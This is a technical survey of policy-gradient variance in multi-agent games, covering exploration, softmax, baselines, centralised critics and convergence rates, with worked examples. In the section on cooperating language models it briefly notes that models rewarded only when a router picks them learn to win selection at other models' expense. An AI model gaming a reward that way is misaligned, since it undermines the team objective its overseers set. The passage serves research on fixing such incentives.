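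In stay-or-go, a run reaches g only if two rare actions coincide. At p = q = 0.01, player 1's true gradient is 0.90, but only about one randomly stopped run in 1,100 reaches g, and every other run gives an estimate of zero. The variance of a single-run estimate is about 1,860, so player 1 has to average about 2,300 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to the size of the gradient.

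### The bound for games

The REINFORCE bound of Giannou and colleagues, 24A/(κ(1−γ)⁴), contains the same factor 1/κ, where κ is now the smallest probability that the player gives any action in any state. The powers of 1/(1−γ) come from the length of the run, and the factor A/κ comes from the squared scores. An action with probability π has a squared score of 1/π² when it is played, so it contributes 1/π on average. Summing over the A actions gives at most A/κ per step.

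The bound contains 1/κ rather than 1/κ² because a rare action has a large score but seldom occurs. The number of states does not appear because the game visits only one state per step. This argument relies on the run length being independent of the action. Daskalakis et al. and Giannou et al. let the stopping probability depend on the actions, but the bound still holds, because the expected remaining length from any point is at most that of a run that always stops with the smallest possible probability.

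The factor 1/κ reflects the actual variance, which is already 1/κ − 1 in the one-state case, whereas the fourth power of the horizon is an artifact of the proof. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos et al., 2021) notes that direct parameterisation alone does not keep the variance finite near the edge of the policy set, and therefore requires every player to explore.

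### Forcing every action to occur

With α-greedy exploration, a player samples from

(1−α) · π + α · (uniform policy),

so each action has at least probability α/A, and the variance bound is of order 1/α. In the one-state case with κ = 0.01, exploration at α = 0.1 raises the paying action's probability to 0.059 and cuts the variance from 99 to 16. However small κ becomes, the variance stays below 2/α − 1 = 19.

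Exploration also biases the update of π, because the gradient is estimated at the α-greedy policy instead of at π. This makes no difference in the one-state case, where the value is linear in the policy and the gradient is the same everywhere. In stay-or-go the gradient changes with the policy. At p = q = 0.9 it is 1.18. With α = 0.1 both players go with probability 0.86, where the gradient is 1.32, so the bias is 0.14. Player 1's exploration accounts for about 0.10 of this and player 2's for about 0.04. At α = 0.01 the total bias is 0.013.

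Giannou and colleagues bound the bias by Gα, where

G = 3nA^(3/2)√S / (1−γ)³,

S is the number of states and A is now the largest number of actions that any player has. For stay-or-go, G is 24,000, so at α = 0.1 the bound on the length of the bias vector is 2,400. The actual length at p = q = 0.9 is 1.8. The linear dependence on α is realistic, but the constant is very loose.

The choice of α thus trades bias against variance. If a player averages M trajectories, the mean squared error of its gradient estimate is at most G²α² + c/(αM), where c is a constant. The α that minimizes this bound shrinks like M^(−1/3), and the bound then shrinks like M^(−2/3). Ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of about 4.6, whereas it would reduce the error of an unbiased estimator with fixed variance by a factor of 10.

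Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the gradient bias by making exploration part of the parameterisation. Their parameters x determine the policy (1−α)x + α/A, and REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient with respect to x. However, a player who cannot improve with any policy of this form may still do better by not exploring. They bound the resulting loss by 2α/(1−γ)³ times a mismatch coefficient, which measures how much more often some state is visited under a best reply than it is drawn from the starting distribution. In stay-or-go with α = 0.1, two players who go as often as they can each go with probability 0.95, and either would gain 0.05 by not exploring.

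A truncated policy set has the same effect. After each update, the player projects its policy onto the set of policies that give every action at least probability α/A, and plays the result unchanged. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) uses this method for players who share a limit on a common cost. Kalogiannis and colleagues use it for a team facing an adversary, and call the usual forced exploration "standard, while rather naive". The truncated set contains exactly the policies of the form (1−α)x + α/A, where x is any policy. Projected updates on it therefore match those of Daskalakis and colleagues, apart from a factor of (1−α)² in the step size. Neither version biases the gradient, but both exclude deterministic policies, which are equilibria in many games. To come within ε of an equilibrium, the players must shrink α along with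 ε, and in the setting of Jordan and colleagues the variance then grows like 1/ε.

Exploration can also change which equilibria exist. In stay-or-go, two players who always stay are at an equilibrium with value 0. If both explore with α = 0.1, each goes at least 5% of the time. At that minimum the derivative for "go" is 4.3, so the players leave the bad equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single defection permanently spoils the game, exploration can instead remove the cooperative equilibrium. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates with probability above 0.89, which is impossible when α is above about 0.23.

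### Softmax policies

A softmax policy gives each action a parameter θ_a and a probability proportional to exp(θ_a). If the player picks action a, the score's entry is 1 − π(a) for a and −π(b) for every other action b. The score's length is at most √2, so the variance bound for reward-to-go, 4R²C²/(1−γ)³, holds with C² = 2 and does not depend on κ.

In the one-state case, the true derivative with respect to the paying action's parameter is κ(1−κ). The estimate is 1−κ with probability κ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is κ(1−κ)³. At κ = 0.01 that is less than 0.01, compared with 99 under direct parameterisation. But the gradient has shrunk as well. The standard deviation divided by the mean is

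√(κ(1−κ)³) / (κ(1−κ)) = √(1/κ − 1),

exactly as before, or 9.95 at κ = 0.01. Whenever a state has two actions, the softmax estimate is the direct estimate multiplied by κ(1−κ), so this equality holds in longer games too. Both methods learn about the rare action only when the player takes it.

Softmax prevents the sudden jumps, since one draw in the one-state case moves a parameter by less than the step size. But it learns slowly where the policy is nearly deterministic. With exact gradients and the same small step size, a softmax player needs about 55 times as many updates as a directly parameterized one to raise κ from 0.01 to 0.5.

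### Settling too early

The small softmax gradient protects a player from giving up on a good action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) studies what happens if a player happens to sample the same action at every draw, and defines an algorithm's committal rate by how quickly the probability of that action approaches 1. An algorithm that reacts too quickly to a run of poor actions can stop trying the better ones.

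Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 and a poor one gives 0.5. A softmax player with a step size of 1 starts with equal probabilities and happens to keep drawing the poor action. After t such draws, the good action still has probability about 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the player will eventually draw the good action with probability 1. This can take a long time, since after 1,000 poor draws the chance is only about 1 in 1,000 per draw.

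The natural policy gradient rescales the softmax gradient so that rare actions can grow as fast as common ones. In the one-state case, it divides the reward by the probability of the action drawn and adds the result to that action's parameter. The good action's probability now falls exponentially during a run of poor draws, and the sum of these probabilities is finite, so the player has a 24% chance of never trying the good action. A smaller step size reduces this chance but never to zero.

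This agrees with the paper's theorems, which show that the sampled softmax gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1, while the natural gradient and a normalised variant can fail. With exact gradients, the latter two would be preferable because they are faster. The theorems concern a single learner in a fixed problem. In a game, an action that was poor when a player abandoned it may become good after the others change their policies, so the player has a further reason to keep trying it.

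*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces the failure to the link between updating and sampling. A player's update changes which actions it will see next, so an early mistake can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct that mistake. The paper proposes sampling from a separate behaviour policy that gives every action a sufficiently high probability. This also keeps the variance finite, which is enough for standard convergence proofs. Finite variance is not strictly necessary, since *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity* cites an earlier finding that a learner can converge even while the variance of its estimates explodes.

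In a game, a player that uses a separate behaviour policy can correct for its own exploration with the same kind of probability ratio that corrects for old data. It cannot correct for the other players' exploration, because it does not see their actions or know their policies. In the example at p = q = 0.9, player 1 could remove the 0.10 from its own exploration but not the 0.04 from player 2's.

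### Starting from any state and action

A simulator that can start from any state and action removes the dependence on κ. In the one-state case, the player can try each action once and know both rewards after two plays. In ordinary play at κ = 0.01, the player would need 100 plays on average to see the rare action once.

In a longer game, the player can use the policy gradient theorem, which needs only the occupancy of each state and the Q-value of each action. In stay-or-go with q = 0.5, player 1 can start one run in s with "go" and another with "stay", and let both players follow their policies from then on. The difference between the two discounted returns, multiplied by the expected discounted visits to s, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Taking the expected visits as known, the table compares the variance of this estimate with that of a discount-weighted REINFORCE estimate from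 one endless run.

| p | True gradient | Variance, REINFORCE | Variance, two simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.2 | 18,800 | 1,910 |
| 0.001 | 44.6 | 210,000 | 2,010 |

As p falls towards zero, the variance for REINFORCE grows in proportion to 1/p, while the variance with a simulator approaches 2,025. A simulator also needs only one start for each state and each of a player's own actions, not for every joint action, because the other players' actions are sampled from their policies.

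Players cannot choose such starts in ordinary play. In the protocol of Daskalakis and colleagues, they can only choose policies and observe the resulting trajectory. A player who explores by trying a rare action changes the game that the others are learning from and, if it keeps doing so, gives up some of its own reward. Giannou and colleagues make a related distinction between players who learn as they go and those who simulate the game to compute an equilibrium offline.

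Exploration also cannot replace the ability to start in any state. Suppose that two players must both choose "go" in five states in a row to reach a reward, and that any "stay" sends them back to the beginning. If both have learned to choose "stay" but explore with α = 0.1, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0025⁵, or about once in ten trillion. The variance bound still holds, but nearly every estimate is zero. The convergence guarantees therefore also depend on a mismatch coefficient, which is finite only if the starting distribution covers the states that matter. Starting some runs in each of the five states would give the players part of the access that a simulator provides.

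## Noise from the other players and how baselines reduce it

Every player in a Markov game may act at random, and each player's return depends on what all of them do. A player with a high return cannot tell from the return alone whether its own action was good or the others happened to choose well. This gets harder with more players. A player can remove much of the noise by subtracting a baseline, which is any quantity that does not depend on its own action, from the return before multiplying by the score.

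### Coin flips with a shared reward

Suppose n players act once. Each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each receives the sum of all n choices as its reward. Player 1 picks 1 with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)), where θ is its policy's only parameter. At θ = 0, the policy's score is 1/2 if player 1 picks 1 and −1/2 if it picks 0. The true gradient is 1/4 for any number of players.

The REINFORCE estimate is the sum times the score. The squared score is always 1/4, and the sum has mean n/2 and variance n/4, so

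variance = (n²/4 + n/4)/4 − (1/4)² = (n² + n − 1)/16.

If player 1 subtracts the average return, n/2, only the variance of the sum remains in the first term, and the variance of the estimate falls to

(n/4)/4 − (1/4)² = (n − 1)/16.

If player 1 also sees the others' choices, it can subtract their sum plus 1/2, which is the expected reward given those choices. This leaves its own choice minus 1/2. Multiplying that by the score gives 1/4 on every play, so the variance is zero.

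The table shows how many plays player 1 must average before the standard deviation of its estimate is no larger than the gradient itself.

| Players | No baseline | Average return | Others' choices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 109 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,099 | 99 | 1 |

Without a baseline, most of the growth in variance comes from the size of the typical return rather than from its randomness. A constant baseline removes that part, but removing the rest requires a baseline that uses the other players' actions.

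### Why a baseline adds no bias

Let b be any function of the state and of the other players' actions at step t. The players randomise independently given the state, so player i's action still follows π_i once the state and the others' actions are fixed. Therefore

E[ b · z_t | s_t, a_−i,t ] = b · Σ over a of π_i(a|s_t) ∇_i log π_i(a|s_t) = 0,

because the score has mean zero in every state. Subtracting b from the return changes the estimate on individual runs but not on average. The baseline may vary from state to state and may use anything that happened before step t. It may even be random. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, require only that learning the player's own action would not change the baseline's expected value.

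A baseline must not use anything that the action influences. Suppose player 1 in stay-or-go subtracts the discounted value of the next state, which is 9 if the game moves to g and 6.23 if it stays in s. Given the next state, the return from s averages exactly that amount, so the estimate for p averages 0 instead of 4.26.

A less obvious bias arises when a player averages the returns of M runs and uses that average as the baseline for each of them. Each run's own return then makes up 1/M of its baseline, which multiplies the gradient estimate by 1 − 1/M on average. With four runs, the estimate is on average a quarter too small. Averaging only the other M − 1 runs removes this bias.

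An outdated or badly fitted baseline leaves more variance than an accurate one but adds no bias, whereas a learned value function used in place of later rewards does add bias. Under direct parameterisation, a baseline shifts the gradient entries for all of a state's actions by the same amount, and the projection removes this shift.

### The baseline with the least variance

Fix the state and whatever else the baseline may use, and let G be the return. The mean of z(G − b) does not depend on b, so the best b minimises the mean square, E[‖z‖²(G − b)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

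b* = E[‖z‖² G] / E[‖z‖²].

The best baseline, b*, is an average return that gives more weight to actions with longer score vectors z, whereas the state's value weights actions only by their probability. Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² · E[‖z‖²] to the variance.

With two actions the formula becomes simple. In stay-or-go the squared score is 1/p² for "go" and 1/(1−p)² for "stay". Multiplying by the probabilities leaves weights of 1/p and 1/(1−p), so

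b* = (1−p) · Q(go) + p · Q(stay).

The baseline b* weights each action's value by the other action's probability. If player 1 knew the Q-values exactly, both actions would produce the same gradient estimate, Q(go) − Q(stay), so its own choice of action would cause no noise. At p = 0.5, b* equals the state's value.

Player 1 does not know the Q-values when it uses REINFORCE with random stopping. Let Z be the sum of its scores in s and R its total reward. Subtracting a constant c from the reward gives a mean square of

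E[Z²R²] − 2c · E[Z²R] + c² · E[Z²] = 1,395 − 146.8c + 12.3c².

With the state's value as the baseline, c = 6.92, the estimate's mean square is 968. Subtracting the squared gradient leaves a variance of about 950, down from 1,377. The best constant baseline, c = 5.96, gives a variance of 939. Both baselines remove less than a third of the variance, because most of the noise comes from the stopping time, which no function of the state can predict. With discount weights, which involve no stopping time, subtracting the state's value removed over 90% of the variance.

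The difference between b* and the state's value matters more when a rare action is very good. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a softmax player that picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where the actions have values 2, 1 and 100. The state's value is the probability-weighted average, 11.7, but b* is about 43.7 because the two rare actions have much longer score vectors. The variance is 1,015 with the state's value as the baseline and 673 with b*.

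Late in training the pattern usually reverses, and the state's value lies above b* because the good actions are common and have small score vectors. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as useful optimism, because ordinary outcomes fall below a high baseline.

Learning also depends on more than the variance of the updates. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax learners in one-step problems with fixed rewards. Different baselines give the same expected update at any given policy, and the learner reaches the best action with every baseline compared, but the paths differ. With the exact value as baseline, every update after some point raises the best action's probability. With no baseline, if another action also has a positive reward, that probability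 never stops falling occasionally, because every positive reward reinforces whichever action the learner draws. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum-variance baseline led to slower and less stable learning than the ordinary value.

### Critics that see everyone's actions

Interest in baselines for many players grew with deep reinforcement learning. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, illustrated the difficulty with N players who each pick 0 or 1 with equal probability and receive 1 only if all pick 1. (Their formal statement rewards any unanimous choice, which would make the true gradient zero, but their proof uses this version.) A single estimate is zero unless everyone picks 1, so it points the right way with probability 0.5^N, or 1 in 1,024 for ten players. The standard deviation of the estimate falls as N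 grows, but the gradient falls faster, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1/√(2^N − 1).

A baseline hardly helps here because the reward is too rare, and subtracting a number does not make it more frequent. Even if player 1 knows the others' choices, it learns something only when all of them pick 1, which happens about once in 512 plays with ten players.

Lowe and colleagues proposed giving each player a centralised critic, a learned Q-function that takes every player's action as input. The players need the critics only in training. Afterwards each acts on its own observations, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. Given all the players' actions, the probabilities of the next state no longer change as the other players learn, although the value of that state still does. In a task that required communication, agents trained this way reached their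 target in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for the same method with decentralised critics and 13.6% for REINFORCE. In a navigation task with six agents, the average distance to the targets was almost identical with and without centralised critics (3.345 and 3.350).

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used such a critic to build a baseline. Their method, COMA, subtracts

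b(s, a_−i) = Σ over a′ of π_i(a′|s) · Q(s, a′, a_−i),

the average value over player i's own possible actions while the others' actions stay as they were. The baseline is "counterfactual" because it asks what the team would have received if player i had drawn its action again. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), a single critic network can serve all players if it also receives the player's identity. On combat tasks from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and ended higher than other multi-agent actor-critic methods.

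Kuba and colleagues then worked out where the variance comes from. With a joint critic it has three sources: which state the game is in, what the other players do, and what the player itself does. A baseline can reduce only the third. They also compared a joint critic Q(s, a) with a critic Q_i(s, a_i) that knows only the player's own action and averages over the others'. If both critics are exact, the joint one always gives at least as much variance, and the excess at a given state is

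E[ ‖z‖² · (Q(s, a) − Q_i(s, a_i))² ].

The excess variance, summed over steps with discounting, is at most (n−1)(εB)²/(1−γ²). Here B is the largest possible norm of the score, and ε is the most a player's action can move the joint value from its average over that player's actions. The coin-flip game attains this bound exactly, with B = ε = 1/2, and γ = 0 because the game has one step. For COMA the bound is (εB)²/(1−γ²), which does not grow with n.

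Stay-or-go shows the same effects in a single visit to s. The joint value is 9 if both players go and 6.23 otherwise. The table gives the variance of the term that one visit adds to player 1's estimate when the critics are exact.

| Critic | No baseline | State's value | Counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, Q(s, a) | 195.6 | 3.83 | 1.92 |
| Own action only, Q_1(s, a_1) | 191.7 | 0 | – |

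The last 1.92 of the variance comes from player 2, and no baseline can remove it. "Go" is worth 2.77 more than "stay" when player 2 goes and the same when player 2 stays, so the quantity player 1 is estimating depends on player 2's coin flip. The own-action critic averages over that coin flip in advance.

Lowe and colleagues argued that a centralised critic helps because it removes uncertainty about the other players' actions. This is true when the critic is compared with sampled returns, but not when it is compared with an exact own-action critic. In practice, the centralised critic's advantage is that it is easier to learn, because the own-action critic goes out of date whenever another player changes its policy.

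Kuba and colleagues also tested a version of b* for neural networks, which computes the score lengths from the last layer only. It improved COMA on three StarCraft tasks, and adding it to a multi-agent form of PPO made the gradient's size more stable on all eight tasks they measured.

### When more information adds noise

More information does not always make a baseline less noisy. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Two players learn as a pair, and four others follow fixed policies. All six pick 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 if all six agree. Before play, the four others jointly become either "mostly 0", where each picks 0 with probability 0.9, or "mostly 1", where each picks 1 with probability 0.75. The two types are equally likely. The two learners always pick the same number. One critic takes the others' type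 as input and the other does not.

The estimated advantage of picking 0 is the reward minus the baseline. If the pair picks 0 with probability 0.8, the variance of this estimate is 0.221 with the uninformed critic and 0.124 with the informed one. If the pair picks 0 with probability 0.2, the variance is still 0.221 with the uninformed critic but rises to 0.265 with the informed one. (The paper prints 0.281, but its terms add up to 0.265.) In this second case, the pair's value is 0.254 against "mostly 1" and 0.131 against "mostly 0", but picking 0 earns a reward almost only against "mostly 0". The informed baseline is therefore lower where the reward for picking 0 is higher, so subtracting it adds variance.

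McAlinden and colleagues derive the general condition. Across the situations that only the informed critic can tell apart, the baseline lowers the variance if its correlation with the action's value exceeds half the ratio of their standard deviations, σ_V/(2σ_Q). They conjecture that the informed critic usually wins on average over the actions a policy takes, because the failures concern actions it seldom picks. Their own counterexample fits the conjecture narrowly, since the average variance of the advantage falls from 0.151 to 0.147. But rare actions have long scores, and the variance of the gradient still rises. For one logit parameter that controls the pair's choice, the gradient variance in a single step is:

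| Baseline | Others' type unknown | Others' type known |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.0343 | 0.0394 |
| b* | 0.0326 | 0.0242 |

Knowing the type raises the variance by 15% if the pair subtracts the value, but lowers it by 26% if the pair subtracts b*. The reduction follows from a general result that Ben-Gal and Tong prove, that the best attainable variance never rises when the baseline may use more information. The 15% increase comes from using the value as the baseline.

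In stay-or-go with random stopping, where play can last several steps, a baseline that also uses player 2's action is 7.62 when player 2 goes and 6.23 when it stays. This baseline lowers the variance of each step's term, but it also makes the terms of different steps more strongly correlated, so the variance of the whole estimate rises slightly, from 950 to 960.

In experiments, the informed critics still did at least as well. McAlinden and colleagues trained two algorithms on the coordination game, a hunting game and a StarCraft task. In the hunting game, the informed version of one algorithm did significantly better with three of four kinds of unfamiliar teammate. In StarCraft, the advantage with unfamiliar teammates was significant for only one algorithm.

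### What it costs to know the others' actions

An independent learner can subtract the state's value because it can estimate that value from its own record. It cannot use a counterfactual baseline, since it never sees the other players' actions. To use one, the players can either train together in one program that has access to everything, as in COMA, or send each other their actions at every step.

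Central training is easy when one developer controls the simulator, but implausible for rival firms in a market. It also needs a critic over joint actions. With ten players and two actions each, that critic must value 1,024 joint actions in every state, while a critic over one player's own actions values only two. A neural network does not have to store each value separately, but Foerster and colleagues leave the difficulty of training centralised critics for many agents to future work. Lowe and colleagues let each player learn a model of the others' policies instead of being told them, though the player must still observe what the others see and do.

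Players can sometimes send less than the full list of actions. In the coin-flip game, player 1 needs only the sum of the others' choices, which is a single number for any n.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how fast the noise grows with the number of agents and proposed a remedy that does not rely on a better baseline. In their test game, N agents each send one unit of demand to one of N resources and share a cost for overloading them. The game is simple enough that the true gradient can be computed, so they could measure the variance of the usual estimate directly. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than in proportion to the number of agents.

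One remedy uses an engineering model of the system, such as a queueing model that gives the ideal load on each server. Each agent works out whether its action moved the system towards or away from that reference, using only the quantities its action affects. It multiplies the result by its score and mixes this guidance with the ordinary gradient, with weight w on the guidance. The variance of the guidance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

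Unlike a baseline, guidance changes the mean of the estimate. Yang and Liu prove that it does not move the stationary points, assuming that the reference does not depend on the policies and that moving towards it always improves the reward. If the engineering model is wrong, the guidance introduces bias. Their claim that the variance does not depend on N also requires w to approach 1 as N grows. With 1,500 agents in the test game and w = 0.9, the value they used for 100 agents or more, the ordinary gradient would still contribute 0.1² × 5,700 = 57 to the variance, compared with 0.9² × 2 = 1.6 from the guidance.

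The method still worked well where a good model existed. In a simulated data centre where agents assign jobs to servers, it matched two standard methods with 2 agents. With 10 agents, its final reward was −9.7, compared with −29.4 and −28.7 for the standard methods. With 1,500 agents, it came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average, and it slightly outperformed a scheduling rule that uses information about the whole system (−10.4 against −10.7). With 50 agents, a weight of 0.2 gave a slightly better final result than 0.8, which suggests that the ordinary gradient contains information that the reference lacks.

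### Credit among cooperating language models

Several language models can work on one question and receive a shared reward for the final answer. Each model is then a player, and its action is a whole text. The developer usually trains all the models and can read everything they write, so observing the other players takes no extra computation. The main computational burden is generating and grading extra text.

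Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. If both receive the same reward, the Thinker gets credit even when the Solver would have been right alone. Their method has the Solver also answer without the Thinker's text, and rewards the Thinker with the team's reward minus the Solver's solo reward. The solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run, so its reward is a valid baseline. Subtracting it lowers the variance only if it is closer to b* than zero is. Without the Solver there is no answer to compare against, so the Solver instead receives a blend of the team's reward and its own solo reward.

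With the GRPO optimiser, the method scored between 1.0 and 2.2 points higher than shared reward on 500 mathematics problems for all four base models. These gains are within the sampling error of about 2 points for a test of this size. On a smaller test of competition problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because it used extra grading that shared reward did not need.

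Ben-Gal and Tong study a different arrangement, in which several models answer the same question and a router picks one answer to be graded. Rewarding only the model whose answer was picked gives a biased estimate. Suppose two models both answer correctly and the router picks the first with probability 0.8. The first model then earns 0.8 on average, although removing it would not change the group's reward. Models trained this way learn to get picked at the expense of the others. Giving every model the group's reward is unbiased but noisy. Subtracting from each model's reward what the router would have obtained without that model reduces the noise and keeps the estimate unbiased.

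That baseline has to be estimated, because only the picked answer gets a grade. Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise of each method relative to shared reward, using three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The exact baseline had a relative noise of 0.37. A standard estimate that divides by the router's probability of picking each answer had a relative noise of 1.90 early in training and 15.4 later, when the router had become confident and some of those probabilities were tiny. A variant without the division reduced it to 0.73. In training runs with three models, however, no method did better than shared reward.

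The benefit appeared with more players. Before training, the relative noise of a removal baseline was 0.41 with three models, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. For a test with nine models, Ben-Gal and Tong fixed their predictions in advance and had the router pick uniformly, which keeps the division harmless. Copies that learned with the removal baseline beat copies that learned from shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the best learning rate for shared reward, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies collapsed, but no removal-baseline copies did. Rewarding only the picked model also did fairly well, losing 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not a statistically clear difference. That rule had no bias in this test because a uniform router ignores the answers.

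## From estimator error to convergence rates in potential games

The amount of play needed to reach an equilibrium depends on how many updates the players make and how accurate each gradient estimate must be. Researchers understand this best for Markov potential games, where all the players' gradients come from a single function. The standard argument for these games gives order ε^−5 sampled steps to reach a Nash gap of ε.

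### One function for all players

A Markov game is a potential game if some function Φ of the joint policy satisfies, for every player i, every starting state and every change of policy from π_i to π_i′,

V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i).

If all players receive the same rewards, as in stay-or-go, their common value serves as Φ. A Markov game also has a potential if the players cannot influence the transitions and each state, taken alone, is a potential game.

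Φ can rise while the players' total payoff falls. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier, we can set Φ to 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 5 − 3 = 2 if the other cooperates and 1 − 0 = 1 if the other defects, which matches the changes in Φ. Φ is highest when both defect, which gives the lowest total payoff.

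The definition implies that player i's gradient equals the gradient of Φ with respect to player i's policy. When all players follow their own gradients at the same time, they perform gradient ascent on Φ without knowing Φ or communicating. Any joint policy that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, but there can be Nash equilibria that don't maximise Φ, such as the one in stay-or-go where both players always stay.

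### Gradient domination and the mismatch coefficient

Gradient ascent finds policies that are nearly stationary, meaning that no small change helps much. A player's value is not a concave function of its policy, so a large change might still help a lot. Gradient domination rules this out because it bounds the gain from any change by a multiple of the first-order gain, which is the gain the gradient predicts.

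The proof starts from an exact formula for the gain, the performance difference lemma. If only player i changes its policy, its value changes by

Σ over x of λ′(x) · Σ over a of [π_i′(a|x) − π_i(a|x)] · Q_i(x, a),

where λ′ is the occupancy measure under the new policy and Q_i contains the action values under the old one. In stay-or-go at p = q = 0.5, the best reply p = 1 has λ′(s) = 1/0.55 = 1.82, so the gain is 1.82 × 0.5 × 1.385 = 1.26, which is the Nash gap.

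The first-order gain has the same form, with the old occupancy λ in place of λ′. Here it is 3.08 × 0.5 × 1.385 = 2.13. Suppose that λ′(x) is at most D · λ(x) in every state when the new policy is a best reply. In each state the largest first-order gain is never negative, because the player could keep its current policy there. Replacing λ′ by Dλ therefore cannot lower the bound, and

gain from the best reply ≤ D · largest first-order gain.

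D is the largest mismatch coefficient over all joint policies. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat and colleagues prove this inequality for each player separately, including for objectives more general than sums of rewards. Because of this inequality, stationary policies and Nash equilibria coincide. D is at most 1/((1−γ) · ρ_min), where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* uses coefficients that compare state visits with the starting distribution or with the best possible reference distribution.

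A small example shows why D matters. In the first state, a player can enter a second state or end the run. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and then the run ends. Play starts in the second state in 1% of runs and in the first state otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If the player never enters the second state and picks the zero-reward action there, entering has no benefit. The only first-order gain is 0.01, from choosing better in the 1% of runs that start in the second state. The best reply gains 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.901. This is about 90 times as much, and the best reply's discounted visits to the second state are higher by the same factor. If no run started there, the gradient would be zero, D would be infinite, and the player would be stuck.

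Aydın and Eksin allow infinitely many states and actions, where this argument can't be used. They prove convergence to stationary points of the potential at a rate of order ε^−2, but these points need not be Nash equilibria.

### Counting updates with exact gradients

Suppose first that the players know their gradients. At each update, every player moves its policy by 1/K times its gradient and projects the result onto valid probabilities. K is the smoothness constant of Φ, meaning that the gradients of Φ at two joint policies differ by at most K times the distance between the policies. *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives K = 2nγA/(1−γ)³ for discounted games.

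The number of updates follows in three steps:

1. An update that moves the joint policy by a distance m raises Φ by at least Km²/2. Φ can rise by at most its range ΔΦ, so over T updates the average of m² is at most 2ΔΦ/(KT).
2. After a move of length m, no player has a first-order gain above 2Km√(2S), where S is the number of states and √(2S) is the largest distance between two policies of one player.
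3. Gradient domination turns this into a bound on the Nash gap by multiplying it by D.

Together they give

average Nash gap ≤ 4D · √(S · K · ΔΦ / T),

so T = 16 D² S K ΔΦ / ε² updates are enough for an average gap of ε. Barakat and colleagues prove the same ε^−2 dependence. The number of players enters through the sum of their action counts rather than the product, because each player updates only its own policy.

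The bound describes the worst case. In stay-or-go, K is 7,200, ΔΦ is 9 and only the state s matters. D is 1, because a player's best reply never spends more time in s than its current policy does. For ε = 0.1 the bound is about 100 million updates. Starting from p = q = 0.5 with the same step size, the players need about 2,900 updates. After about 4,200 updates they reach p = q = 1 exactly, and the gap is zero.

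There are two reasons for the difference. First, K has to cover the sharpest curvature anywhere in the policy set. The second derivative of the value with respect to p reaches 1,620 near p = 0 and q = 1 but is only about 12 at p = q = 0.5. Second, the bound allows for long stretches where the gradient is tiny, whereas the players in stay-or-go clearly prefer "go" throughout. Etesami cites an analysis by Sun and co-authors that uses such clear preferences to reduce the count to order 1/ε for natural policy gradients with exact values.

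### What sampling adds

When players estimate their gradients, let σ² be the mean squared error of the joint estimate. Projection never moves two points further apart, so a noisy update lands within (length of the error)/K of the exact one. Cheng and colleagues use this fact to compare each sampled policy with a "shadow" policy that the exact gradient would have produced. Carrying the error through the three steps above gives

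average squared gap ≤ 68 · D² · S · (K · ΔΦ / T + σ²).

The first term falls as the players make more updates, but the second does not. With a fixed step size, each estimate must therefore be accurate enough by itself, and the count becomes:

1. **Updates.** The first term requires T of order ε^−2.
2. **Exploration.** If every action keeps probability at least α/A, a player's best allowed policy falls short of its true best reply by at most α/(1−γ)². To keep this below ε, α must be of order ε.
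3. **Trajectories per update.** The variance of one trajectory's estimate is of order 1/α, and so of order 1/ε. Averaging M trajectories must bring it down to ε², so M is of order ε^−3.
4. **Total.** T · M is of order ε^−5. A trajectory length H of order log(1/ε)/(1−γ) keeps the truncation bias small and adds only a logarithmic factor.

Reducing the target ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of updates by 100, the trajectories per update by 1,000 and the total number of trajectories by 100,000.

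Away from the edges of the policy set, the players can reach this total without large batches by using one trajectory per update and a smaller step size η. The average squared gradient is then at most 2ΔΦ/(ηT) + ηKσ². With σ² of order 1/ε, η must be of order ε³, and T is again of order ε^−5.

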